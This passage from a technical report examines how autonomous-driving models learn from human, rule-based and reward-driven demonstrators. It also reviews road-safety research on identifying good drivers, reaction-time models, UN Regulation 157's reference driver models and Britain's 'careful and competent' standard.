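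Leaving out the human demonstrations had a larger effect. When the team trained on real scenes alone and removed the human paths, the smaller model's score fell from 38.3 to 37.6 and the larger model's from 41.9 to 38.8. The paper's best results still used human driving in the real scenes, although its discussion is headed "Reward is All You Need".

### An expert that slows down before anyone appears

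A parked van with a pedestrian behind it is also a good test of a designed demonstrator. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, inserted parked vehicles and pedestrians into reconstructions of real streets and wrote a rule-based expert to drive past them. The expert slows to 4 metres per second, about 9 mph, before it reaches the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone is behind it. If a pedestrian appears, the expert waits half a second to simulate reaction time, then brakes to stop one metre short of the pedestrian.

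If the pedestrian appears $d$ seconds before the car would reach her, the car is $4d$ metres away. It covers 2 metres during the reaction delay and has to leave 1 metre at the end, so the braking it needs is

$$a=\frac{4^2}{2(4d-3)}=\frac{8}{4d-3}$$

metres per second squared. At 1.5 seconds this is 2.7, which is moderate braking. Now suppose that the pedestrian steps out at the same distance, 6 metres, but the car is doing 8 metres per second. The reaction delay uses up 4 metres and the margin another, leaving one metre in which to stop. That would take 32 metres per second squared, and the paper's limit for its own expert is 8. Most of the safety in this demonstration comes from the driving before the pedestrian is visible.

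Luo and colleagues trained AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two driving systems built on general-purpose image-and-language models, for five rounds, each time adding more examples at the difficulty levels where the model still failed. Ordinary recorded driving stayed at 80% of the training mix. In open-loop tests, the share of paths that avoided the pedestrian at the critical moments rose from 26% to 58% for AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive. The models mostly learned to slow down in advance, which both did much more often after training. The share of scenes in which they braked harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 9% to 12% for AutoVLA and from 5% to 19% for ReCogDrive.

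Success in the open-loop test did not guarantee better driving. Luo and colleagues also let the models drive in simulation. They then gave the models DAgger-style closed-loop training, in which the rule-based expert supplied the corrections. Finally, they put ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Test | Original model | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
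|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA in simulation, hit the pedestrian | 36% | 75% | 12% |
| ReCogDrive in simulation, hit the pedestrian | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| ReCogDrive in simulation, passed safely | 15% | 43% | 86% |
| ReCogDrive on the track, passed safely | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After open-loop training, AutoVLA proposed better paths but hit the pedestrian twice as often. For ReCogDrive, the version that did best in simulation did worse on the track than the version it was meant to improve on. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training made the model concentrate on the first half-second of its plan. But five trials per version are too few to establish much. If the original and the open-loop version were equally good and succeeded in five of their ten combined trials, the open-loop version would have at least four of those successes about 10% of the time by chance.

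The team also gave the models matching scenes with a parked vehicle and no pedestrian. When they left these scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75% to 94%. But in scenes without a pedestrian, the model's progress fell from 67% of the expert's to 22%, because it had learned to brake for parked vehicles in general. Measuring only collisions would have made the worse training set look much better.

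The same method made models less likely to skip a proper stop at stop signs, a habit they tend to pick up from human recordings. The expert stops half a metre before the line and waits two seconds if there is no cross traffic. Before training, AutoVLA made a proper stop within 5 metres of the line in 10% of the open-loop tests and ReCogDrive in none. After four rounds, the figures were 90% and 67%. Luo and colleagues chose tasks their models were likely to fail, so the low starting figures don't measure how often the human drivers in the original data stopped. Still, the result shows that a demonstrator who always stops can change a model's behaviour at stop signs without anyone having to find the rare human drivers who always stop.

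Luo and colleagues used one expert per task, so they can't say whether a different one would have worked better. A longer reaction delay or a faster approach would have taught the car something different. With DAgger, someone has to say what the car should have done, even in an emergency, and their expert makes that practical. For a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, engineers can write the answer as a formula and apply it thousands of times, because nobody disputes that the car should stop before reaching her.

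### Rewarding the paths that raters preferred

Raters can also replace the demonstrator for part of the training. Rowe and colleagues first trained their model, Poutine, to copy 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then trained it with a reward based on the raters' grades for Waymo's 479 validation scenes. For each scene, the model produced eight paths, and software used the grades to give each path a Rater Feedback Score. Training made the paths that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

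Poutine scored 7.91 on Waymo's separate test set when trained only by copying, and 7.99 after further training with a reward. It came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge with the higher score, but the copying-only version would have come second. The test was open-loop, and the reward used the same formula as the test, so the gain shows that a model can learn a little more about what Waymo's raters like, but not that it would have fewer crashes.

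The choice of recordings seems to have mattered more than the reward. The copying-only model scored 8.12 on the validation scenes. Leaving out the Japanese driving lowered its score to 7.95, and leaving out Waymo's rare scenes lowered it more. Without the written explanations, which a larger model generated to say why each recorded driver acted as they did, the score was 7.94. The reward's gain of 0.08 was measured on different scenes, so the comparison is rough.

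That larger model had been shown the driver's future path and asked to explain it. Nobody checked the explanations by hand. If a driver braked because of a text message, the larger model would still have looked for a reason in the street, and Poutine would have learned that reason along with the braking.

To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to train the same copying-only model twice, once rewarding the paths that raters liked and once rewarding closeness to the logged path. Rowe and colleagues tested only the first. Their reward also depends on only 1,437 grades, covering three paths in each of 479 scenes, so the habits of individual raters could noticeably affect what the model learns.

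### Driving without human demonstrations

Some recent systems learn to drive without imitating people. In self-play, copies of one model drive among each other in a simulator, and each receives rewards and penalties based on outcomes. Because the surrounding cars run the same model, they improve as it does.

According to *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, researchers at Apple showed in 2025 that GIGAFLOW, a model trained through self-play on purely synthetic data, could drive on the field's standard planning benchmarks without further training and beat earlier results achieved under the same condition. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have released an open version trained entirely on CARLA's maps, which they say matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark results and trains on one graphics processor instead of eight. They also argue that copying works well for regular driving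 but carries over poorly to new situations, where they expect self-play to help.

A related system, *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), uses recorded traffic but not the recorded driver's choices. It turns real logs into simulated streets and trains a "teacher" in them by reward. A second, camera-only model then learns to copy the teacher. When the teacher also did some searching for good actions while driving, it averaged 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan scenes, in tests with both replayed and reactive traffic. It scored higher than the recorded human driving on all three.

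The nuPlan score overstates the system's advantage over the recorded human, because part of the score comes from reactive tests, which put a fixed recording at a disadvantage. The system also still relies on an expert. Its teacher is a privileged demonstrator, like PDM-Lite, and the camera-only model could learn from it the same unsafe habits that LEAD was designed to prevent.

A reward replaces the demonstrator's judgment with the designer's, including on questions the designer may not have thought about. Imagine a reward that takes away 0.1 points for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a crash. If a full stop at a stop sign takes four seconds longer than rolling through, it costs 0.4 points. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than one crash in every

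$$\frac{1000}{0.4}=2500$$

stops. Someone who rolls through ten stop signs a day would have to crash about every eight months to reach that rate. Real drivers who roll through crash far less often than that, so a model trained on this reward would learn to roll at most signs, and it would do so without ever having watched a human driver. To get a full stop, the designer has to add a separate penalty for not stopping.

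The size of each penalty reflects a judgment about how to drive. A large penalty for crossing a solid line keeps the car in its lane, but may also leave it stuck behind a fallen tree when the other side of the road is clear. A reward designer has to settle such conflicts in advance, whereas a human demonstrator settles them case by case, well or badly. Self-play can provide millions of attempts at a situation, but only if someone has built it into the simulator and decided which outcomes to reward.

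## What road-safety research says about good drivers

A company that wants to train a car on good drivers could identify them by asking people how well they drive, giving them a test, looking up their crash records or measuring how they brake and corner. Researchers have studied all of these methods, mostly for licensing and insurance. Several can separate safer groups of drivers from riskier ones, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether a particular person is an expert.

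### Asking drivers about themselves

Self-ratings are the least useful measure, because most people rate themselves as better than most other drivers. In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked people in Sweden and the United States to compare their driving with that of the other participants. Among the Americans, 93% placed themselves in the more skilful half of their group and 88% in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. More than 90% thought they were safer than the middle-ranked driver. The share who thought they were more skilful was 91% on one answer scale and 78% on another that let people place themselves exactly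 in the middle.

Some of this confidence may be justified. In *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013), Rune Elvik points out that a few drivers have most of the crashes. If nine drivers have none and a tenth has ten, the average is one crash each, and nine out of ten drivers are safer than average. Elvik gives real examples in which between about 70% and 90% of drivers are safer than average. Most people can therefore be right when they say they are safer than average, but Svenson and Koppel's team asked for a rank, and only half of a group can be in its top half.

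People also disagree about what good driving is. In *I am a better driver than you think*, Roy and Liersch (2013) asked 88 Californian students to rank seven skills by importance, including alertness, checking blind spots and signalling, and to rate themselves on each. The students gave themselves about 81 out of 100 for the skill they thought most important and 63 for the least important. When Roy and Liersch sorted the same ratings by what the students believed other people valued, the pattern largely disappeared. A patient driver and a fast driver can therefore both think they are better than others, because they judge driving by different standards.

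In another experiment, Roy and Liersch gave some students a ten-point description of good driving from the National Safety Council, a US safety organization. Whether or not they had read it, students placed themselves about five percentile points higher than they expected others to place them. The gap shrank to about one point only when the instructions said to use the description. Even then, students put themselves near the 70th percentile, and Roy and Liersch accept that differing definitions can't explain the whole effect. They also didn't measure how well anyone drove. Still, a company that pays people to grade driving clips should probably do more than give them a definition, because they may keep using their own.

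### Taking the driving test twice

A driving test relies on an examiner's judgement instead of the driver's, but a learner's result can change from one test to the next. In an experiment at 20 British test centres in late 1998, learners who had booked a test volunteered to take a second one within a few days, with a different examiner, before hearing the result of the first. *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*, by Baughan and Simpson, reported early findings, and *Driving Tests*, by Baughan and Sexton, gives the results for all 366 learners. Only 64% got the same result twice, while 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. If the two results had been unrelated, with the same pass rates, about 52% of learners would have got the same result twice. Of the 137 learners who passed the first test, 42% failed the second.

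The examiners were probably not the main cause, since two examiners sitting in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton think that many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. In Britain a single serious or dangerous fault meant failure. If a driver makes $\lambda$ such faults per test on average, at random, the chance of passing is $e^{-\lambda}$, and the chance that two tests give the same result is

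$$e^{-2\lambda}+\left(1-e^{-\lambda}\right)^2$$

This is 52%, little better than a coin toss, for a learner who averages one serious fault in every two tests, and 83% for a driver who averages one in every ten. So the test is least reliable for people near the pass mark, and a test could still tell an experienced driver from a beginner despite the British result.

Longer or repeated tests should measure driving more reliably. Jones, in *The reliability of driver performance*, found only modest agreement between novices' scores when they repeated a Californian test after two weeks, and suspected that they had learned something in between. When Jones controlled the conditions tightly and repeated the test after half an hour, agreement was extremely high for both novices and experienced drivers. A company could test its demonstrators this way, but it would learn only how they drive under controlled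 conditions with an examiner watching.

Consistent test results would also have to predict something that matters, such as accidents. Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported in their first six months. Men who had passed with many minor faults had no more accidents than men who had passed with few, and among women the relation was weak. But people with many faults also drove less, and less often at night. After adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, they found that more faults were associated with more accidents. The adjusted result is more relevant to choosing demonstrators, because a company that assigns routes and shifts decides how much its drivers drive and when.

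In some US states, a licence is weaker evidence of driving ability than a British one. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) found that Rhode Island's exam covered only the vehicle's controls and manoeuvring, while Kansas also tested people on public roads in traffic.

### Tests of spotting danger

Ordinary driving tests may not include a serious hazard, so some researchers test hazard perception, or how well a driver notices danger as it develops. A British study, *Human factors and driving performance* (1981), measured it on the road and in a simulator and found it relatively important in explaining how well people drove. It was one of many factors, along with attitude to safety, age and annual mileage.

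Stronger recent evidence comes from Ohio, where new drivers took a virtual driving test that simulated common serious crash scenarios. The test covers more than hazard perception because the person also has to drive. In *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), Elizabeth Walshe and colleagues linked the results of 16,914 drivers under 25 to later police crash reports. Drivers in the best class had a crash risk 10% below average, while those with "major issues with dangerous behavior" had a risk 11% above average, according to HealthDay's *Driving Skills at Licensure Can Predict Crashes Early in Licensure* (Gotkine, 2023).

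The worst class therefore crashed about 23% more than the best. That difference is useful to a licensing authority, but it is a poor guide to whether any one driver will crash. If an average new driver had a 10% chance of crashing in the first year (an invented figure), about 91 of every 100 drivers in the best class would avoid a crash that year, compared with about 89 in the worst. The sample contained only young beginners, so the test might separate experienced drivers better or worse.

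Medical Xpress' *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers* (2023) discloses that Dr. Winston, one of the test's inventors, part-owns the company that licenses it. NHTSA and the state of Ohio paid for the data collection, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2023), and the crash reports came from the police.

### Racing drivers, bus drivers and instructors

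Drivers whose work or hobby demands skill are not necessarily safer on ordinary roads, though a company might prefer to hire them. Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, compared holders of national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America in three states with other drivers of the same age and sex. In every state, the racing drivers had more crashes, speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations per driver.

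The racing drivers also drove more, by their own estimates. Leonard Evans notes in *Driver Behavior* (1991) that Williams and O'Neill did further analysis and did not find the extra mileage enough to explain the whole difference. Racing may have encouraged these people to drive more aggressively, or may attract people who already take risks. They might have crashed even more without their training. The study can't separate these explanations, but it undermined a proposal NHTSA was considering at the time for a "Master Driver's License" with privileges for people of proven skill.

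Evans distinguishes between what drivers can do and what they choose to do. Drivers set their own speed and following distance, so they can use extra skill to go faster instead of keeping a larger margin. He adds that severe crashes per mile were about six times as common at age 20 as at age 40, although the younger drivers had sharper eyesight and quicker reactions. A racing driver might therefore set an excellent example of how to control a skidding car, but a poor example of how fast to approach the bend.

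Skill seems to matter more when drivers don't set their own pace. Evans describes a study of bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki from 1947 to 1973. Performance tests correlated strongly with crash rates, and drivers with high or low rates tended to keep them for years. A Canadian study of bus drivers also linked faster information processing to fewer crashes. A British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. These drivers had to follow timetables and routes, much as a hired test driver does. A skills test may therefore be more informative about a company's own demonstrators than about customers who drive as they please, though none of these studies involved drivers recording data for a car to copy.

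Teaching people to drive doesn't guarantee a good driving record. In an older American thesis, Lorenzen examined the records of driver-instruction teachers and found that 41 met the legal definition of a negligent operator. In the previous three years, 15 had been convicted of a major violation such as drunk driving, hit-and-run or driving without a valid licence. Teachers who had trained in physical education had significantly poorer records than the rest. These counts don't show whether instructors are better or worse than other drivers, but they are a reason to check the driving of instructors such as those in L2D.

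### What a clean crash record shows

People seem to take a clean record as proof that they drive well. *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, a study of over 300 drivers by Groeger and Grande, found that those who had driven more without accidents or licence penalties had a higher opinion of their own ability. But crashes are rare enough that a poor driver can easily go years without one.

Police in the United States reported 6,180,241 crashes in 2024, and drivers covered 3,294 billion miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That is one crash every 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve more than one driver, so drivers are involved in crashes more often than that. The National Safety Council cites NHTSA's count of 10.945 million drivers involved, or one for every 301,000 miles. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is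 23.3 million drivers.

If crashes happen at random, with an average of $r$ miles between them, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is

$$e^{-m/r}$$

The table applies this to five years at 12,000 miles a year.

| What is counted | Miles per crash | Average driver stays clean | Driver at twice the risk stays clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 533,000 | 89% | 80% |
| Drivers in police-reported crashes | 301,000 | 82% | 67% |
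| Drivers in all crashes, including unreported ones | 141,000 | 65% | 43% |

The middle row is the fairest for a single driver's official record. Suppose that half the applicants for a job as a demonstrator are average drivers and half are twice as risky. If the company hires only people with five clean years, the riskier drivers will still make up 45% of those it hires, since

$$\frac{0.67}{0.67+0.82}\approx0.45$$

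A person would have to drive about 900,000 miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that they are safer than average. At 12,000 miles a year, that would take 75 years.

A crash is more informative than a clean record, though it still leaves a lot of doubt. Elvik explains how to estimate a driver's long-term crash rate from the number of crashes so far and the spread across the population. In a standard version of the calculation, the estimate for a driver with $x$ crashes is

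$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\mu+\left(1-\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)x$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of crashes per driver in the period and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. With an invented average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.24, a driver with no crashes has an estimated rate of 0.17, and a driver with one has a rate of 0.33. Rejecting everyone who has crashed would lower the average risk of the remaining drivers by about a sixth. It would also reject some people who did nothing wrong, such as a driver hit from behind at a red light.

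Crash records are better for comparing large groups. At the rate in the middle row, 1,000 average drivers would have about 40 crashes in a year and 1,000 drivers at twice the risk would have about 80, a difference too large to be due to chance. A 23% difference, like the one in Ohio, would mean about 40 crashes against 49, which could easily be due to chance, so a company would need several thousand drivers in each group to detect it. The company could compare groups this way to find out whether a test or an interview selects safer drivers, but crash records would not show habits such as rolling through stop signs.

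### Scores from braking, cornering and speed

Telematics scores estimate a driver's risk from driving data recorded by a phone or the car itself. *A Data Driven Action Plan for Safer Roads* (2025), from GHSA, the association of US state highway-safety offices, lists phone handling, speeding, hard braking and aggressive cornering among the inputs. A driver may brake hard several times in a month but crash only once in many years, so a score can reveal differences between drivers sooner than crash records can.

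These measurements are somewhat related to crashes. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) compared driving records with insurance claims and found more claims among people who braked harshly more often, reached higher top speeds, drove at night or made large changes of speed. People who drove twice as far also had fewer than twice as many claims, so a score based on events per mile may favour people who drive a lot. The study supports using telematics to set insurance prices, but a link across thousands of customers doesn't show that any one low-scoring customer drives badly.

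Part of the link between hard braking and crashes may come from the roads. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) used data from Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software, and found more crashes on stretches of road with more hard braking. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* notes that congestion, merging lanes and toll plazas often trigger hard braking on busy highways. Two equally careful drivers can therefore get different scores because one commutes through a toll plaza. A company choosing demonstrators would do better to compare drivers on the same roads at the same times of day.

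A correlation also doesn't show why a driver braked. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), the paper behind Arora and Li's post, acknowledges that researchers have mostly validated such measures through statistical association, and that understanding what causes different crashes takes detailed investigation. Suppose a child runs into the road and a driver doing 30 mph has 20 metres in which to stop, which means slowing at about 4.5 metres per second squared. If the score counts anything above 3 (an invented threshold), this driver loses points for braking, while a driver who never noticed the child and missed her by luck does not.

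This matters little to an insurer, because such stops are rare and a habitual tailgater will brake hard far more often. It matters more when engineers use the same measurements to choose training clips. Removing every clip with hard braking would remove a lot of tailgating, but also the emergency stops that a car most needs to learn from. Keeping them all would teach the car to copy people who braked hard only because they had been following too closely or looking away. To separate these cases, a reviewer has to watch the video and work out when the driver could first have seen the hazard.

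## Judging a driver's response to a sudden hazard

After working out when a driver could first have seen a hazard, a reviewer has to judge how soon a good driver would have acted on it. Engineers use measured response times and formulas, while courts ask what a careful or reasonable person would have done. Both usually know how the event ended, which makes it hard to judge what the driver could have known at the time.

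### Stopping for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead

A car covers some distance before the driver starts braking and some more while it slows down. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the driver's response time and $a$ the rate of braking, the total is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Highway engineers use the same sum to decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see, as *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* explains.

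Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). The driver brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The table varies the response time, the speed and how quickly the brakes reach full force.

| Speed | Response time | Full braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.75 s | At once | 23 m | Stops in time |
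| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | At once | 34 m | Hits her at 26 km/h |
| 45 km/h | 1.5 s | At once | 29 m | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 0.75 s | After 0.6 s | 27 m | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | After 0.6 s | 38 m | Hits her at 39 km/h |

Responding three-quarters of a second later turns a stop with 7 metres to spare into a collision with the pedestrian. The slower driver would still have stopped in time at a slightly lower speed, 45 km/h, but a reviewer who looks only at the moment the pedestrian steps out will blame the response and overlook the speed. The judgment can also depend on a technical assumption. In the last row, where the brakes take 0.6 seconds to build up, the collision is 13 km/h faster even though the driver does nothing differently.

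The same driver could produce both response times, stopping in time with a warning and hitting the pedestrian without one. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) discusses a much-cited 2000 review by Marc Green, which tried to find typical response times for different conditions and concluded that expectation mattered most. Drivers who know when and where a signal will appear can get a foot onto the brake in about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. They take about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path.

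### When the clock starts

A response time depends on whether timing starts when the obstacle comes into view or when the driver perceives it. If a driver takes half a second to notice an obstacle and another second to brake, the response time is 1.5 seconds by the first definition and 1 second by the second. Green's website, Visual Expert, describes a 1986 experiment by Olson and Sivak in which drivers came upon an unexpected obstacle and afterwards returned to the scene to say where they had first seen it, but by then they knew what to look for.

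Another weakness of fixed response times is that people respond sooner when a situation is more urgent. In four driving-simulator studies, the vehicle ahead braked without warning. The average response time was 1.04 seconds in the study with the shortest gap and the hardest braking, and 3.16 seconds in the study with the longest gap. These averages come from only 10 and 8 observations, but the difference is too large for one fixed response time to suit both situations. A driver with a long gap can wait to see whether the car ahead is really stopping, so a late response to a mild event doesn't necessarily show poor attention.

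Real traffic often gives no clear signal from which to time a driver's response. A car on a side road may be visible for several seconds as it approaches a junction, but it isn't alarming until it fails to slow down. For such cases, Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed measuring response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Brake lights ahead are surprising on an open motorway but not on the approach to a red light. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) argues that the older methods predict responses that are too slow in fast-developing situations and too quick in slow ones.

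For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers used video from SHRP2, an American study that recorded thousands of volunteers in their daily driving. They marked when the surprising evidence began and when it became unmistakable, which they defined as the point where the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view at 0.05 radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide reaches this rate at a distance of 20 metres if the gap is closing at about 11 metres per second. At 10 metres, less than 3 metres per second is enough. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time, and for 36 crashes and near-crashes the best-fitting line was

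$$\text{response time}=0.63+0.47\times\text{ramp-up time}$$

with both times in seconds. If the danger is unmistakable at once, the predicted response takes 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become clear, the prediction is about 1.6 seconds.

The line captures a real pattern, but ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation among the 36 events (a correlation of 0.55). When the researchers applied the formula to the four simulator studies, it predicted 0.94 seconds for the fastest average and 2.36 seconds for the slowest, which was actually 3.16 seconds. People also placed the marks by hand. If two annotators differed by 0.3 seconds or more, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 4 metres, they discussed the difference. Otherwise, one of them settled the value.

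A computer can do some of this work by using a model to predict what other road users will do and measuring how badly the prediction fails. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops such measures for use in testing and in the car itself. A standard measure is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. When a car fails to yield, for example, the surprise is 2.3 if the model gave that a 10% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance.

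Timing a response from the moment of surprise still requires a choice about whose expectations to use. A driver who complacently assumes that every side-road car will yield is surprised later than one who has begun to doubt it. If timing starts at the complacent driver's surprise, the delay caused by complacency isn't counted. To judge whether the response was good, a reviewer has to decide what the driver should have expected, which can't be determined from the response data.

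### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision. In conditions that the regulation doesn't specify, the text published by Lexploria requires the system to minimize risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation also sets some rules for driving before any emergency arises. At 50 km/h, for example, the system must stay at least 20.8 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a gap of 1.5 seconds.

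An annex to the regulation expresses the competent and careful driver as two formulas, known as reference driver models. Regulators can simulate each model in a dangerous situation to help judge whether a human could have prevented the crash. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as being able to deal with it. A car held to the standard of an overly careful model would make slow progress.

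The simpler model shares the regulation's name for the ideal driver, the "competent and careful" driver model. For a car cutting in from the next lane, it works like this:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the car moves further out, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
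3. After those 1.15 seconds, it brakes only if the two cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds.
4. Braking reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after another 0.6 seconds.

The model's delay before braking is the same however fast the other car is moving sideways. For example, if a car 1.8 metres wide is in a lane 3.5 metres wide, its side is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the model first detects the movement. At a sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second, the car will have almost reached the marking by the time the model can brake, but at 1.2 metres per second it will already be 0.9 metres inside the other lane.

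The alternative is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It can slow the car early with gentle braking of up to 4 metres per second squared, and brake at up to 6 if a crash looks imminent. Like the other model, it can't steer. Its designers objected that a model that either does nothing or brakes fully can't represent a defensive driver, who slows down before an emergency develops.

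### Testing the models against real near-crashes

The models' designers had compared them with everyday motorway driving. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) seems to be the first study to check them against real emergencies. It used 38 cut-ins from the SHRP2 recordings, in which another car moved abruptly into the driver's lane and the driver braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and removed the driver's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed. They then used each model to determine when the car would brake.

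| Outcome in the 38 events | "Competent and careful" model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

The "competent and careful" model typically responded half a second later than the human drivers. Its three crashes all involved cars that moved sideways quickly, as expected from its fixed delay. 63% of the human drivers began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, while the model did so in 35% of the events in which it braked.

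If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The model failed to prevent three of those 24 crashes. With so few events, the failure rate in similar cut-ins could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Still, a regulator who relied on this model would have classed three crashes as unpreventable even though ordinary people had prevented them. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is neither competent nor careful.

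However, their test favors the human drivers. Every event was a near-crash, so by definition every human driver had avoided the collision, much as NAVSIM's filter guaranteed its human drivers a perfect collision score. Another driver in the same situation might have crashed. The researchers also excluded distracted drivers and those who swerved instead of braking. A fairer comparison would include crashes, as Olleja and colleagues recommend for future work, and an estimate of how many out of 100 careful drivers would have avoided each one.

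The selection also makes it harder to call the Fuzzy Safety Model overcautious. It typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human drivers, but those drivers, two-thirds of them under 35, had come close enough to a crash for the study to record the event, and some may have braked late. Individual cases and ordinary traffic provide better evidence of overcaution. The model once braked for a car two lanes away, and an earlier study of German motorway driving found that it often braked for neighbouring cars that never left their lanes. A car that did this regularly would annoy its passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

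Errors in either direction affect which crashes regulators hold against a system. If the model responds too late, regulators will excuse an automated car for collisions that people can avoid. A model that responds too early may have slowed down long before the dangerous movement began, so it can make a crash look preventable when no careful person would have prevented it. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing the models on every type of situation they are meant to cover.

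### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

Waymo calls its own reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a person who is sober, awake and watching the hazard when it develops. Waymo's researchers built the rear-end version from the 36 SHRP2 events described above, after excluding 14 in which the driver had looked away and one in which the driver was drowsy.

To apply NIEON to a new scene, an analyst writes down what an ordinary driver would expect, for example, that a car on a side road will yield. The analyst then marks the first evidence against that expectation and the moment when the danger becomes unmistakable. The formula gives a response time, and a simulation shows whether braking or steering that quickly would have avoided the crash. Because the response time depends on how fast the danger develops, NIEON accounts for urgency, which Regulation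 157's models do not. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future benchmarks, though they did not test it on their cut-ins.

NIEON is "ideal" only in its attention. Even a very good driver sometimes has to glance at a mirror at the wrong moment, but NIEON never does. Its response time is an average for attentive people, so some of them would react faster. Waymo chose this benchmark and also built the car being judged, but the method is public, and an independent group could repeat the annotations and fit the formula to other data.

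NIEON's main limitation for judging a demonstrator is that it applies only once a conflict has begun. In the pedestrian example, the analyst would give it the car's actual speed, 50 km/h, and check whether it could stop. The analyst might conclude that nobody could, but the comparison leaves out a careful driver who had approached at 45 km/h. The rule-based expert that Luo and colleagues wrote for parked vehicles got most of its safety from slowing down in advance, which a model of emergency responses can't measure.

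### What "careful and competent" means in law

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark in Britain for whether a person is driving safely. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, extends this benchmark to automated vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles under which authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer overall.

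A fleet could have far fewer crashes than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or on the phone, and still fail in situations that any careful person would handle. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. It treats this as a sign that current systems outperform an average driver, but warns that the result may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

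The government has proposed that self-driving cars should at least match careful and competent drivers, but it hasn't fixed a definition of that standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it was too low for a machine. Others thought it was demanding enough, since average drivers fall short of it. The draft describes the standard through ten principles, which include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards "proactively", adjusting to the weather and taking particular care around people at risk. The principles cover lawfulness and consideration, which the reference driver models leave out, but none of them gives a response time. An assessor looking at a collision with one second's warning would therefore still need some model of what a careful driver could do.

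Under one proposed principle, if a company uses human data or comparisons with human drivers to show that its vehicle travels safely, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Most of the datasets that researchers call expert demonstrations could not be shown to meet this standard from outward-facing cameras alone. The principle concerns evidence of safety, so a company might still be free to train on worse drivers as long as the finished car passed.

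According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for lane-keeping systems. The driver would have to be skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could measure people who meet this definition. But qualifying for the programme, like holding an instructor's licence, is weak evidence of how someone would respond to a sudden hazard.

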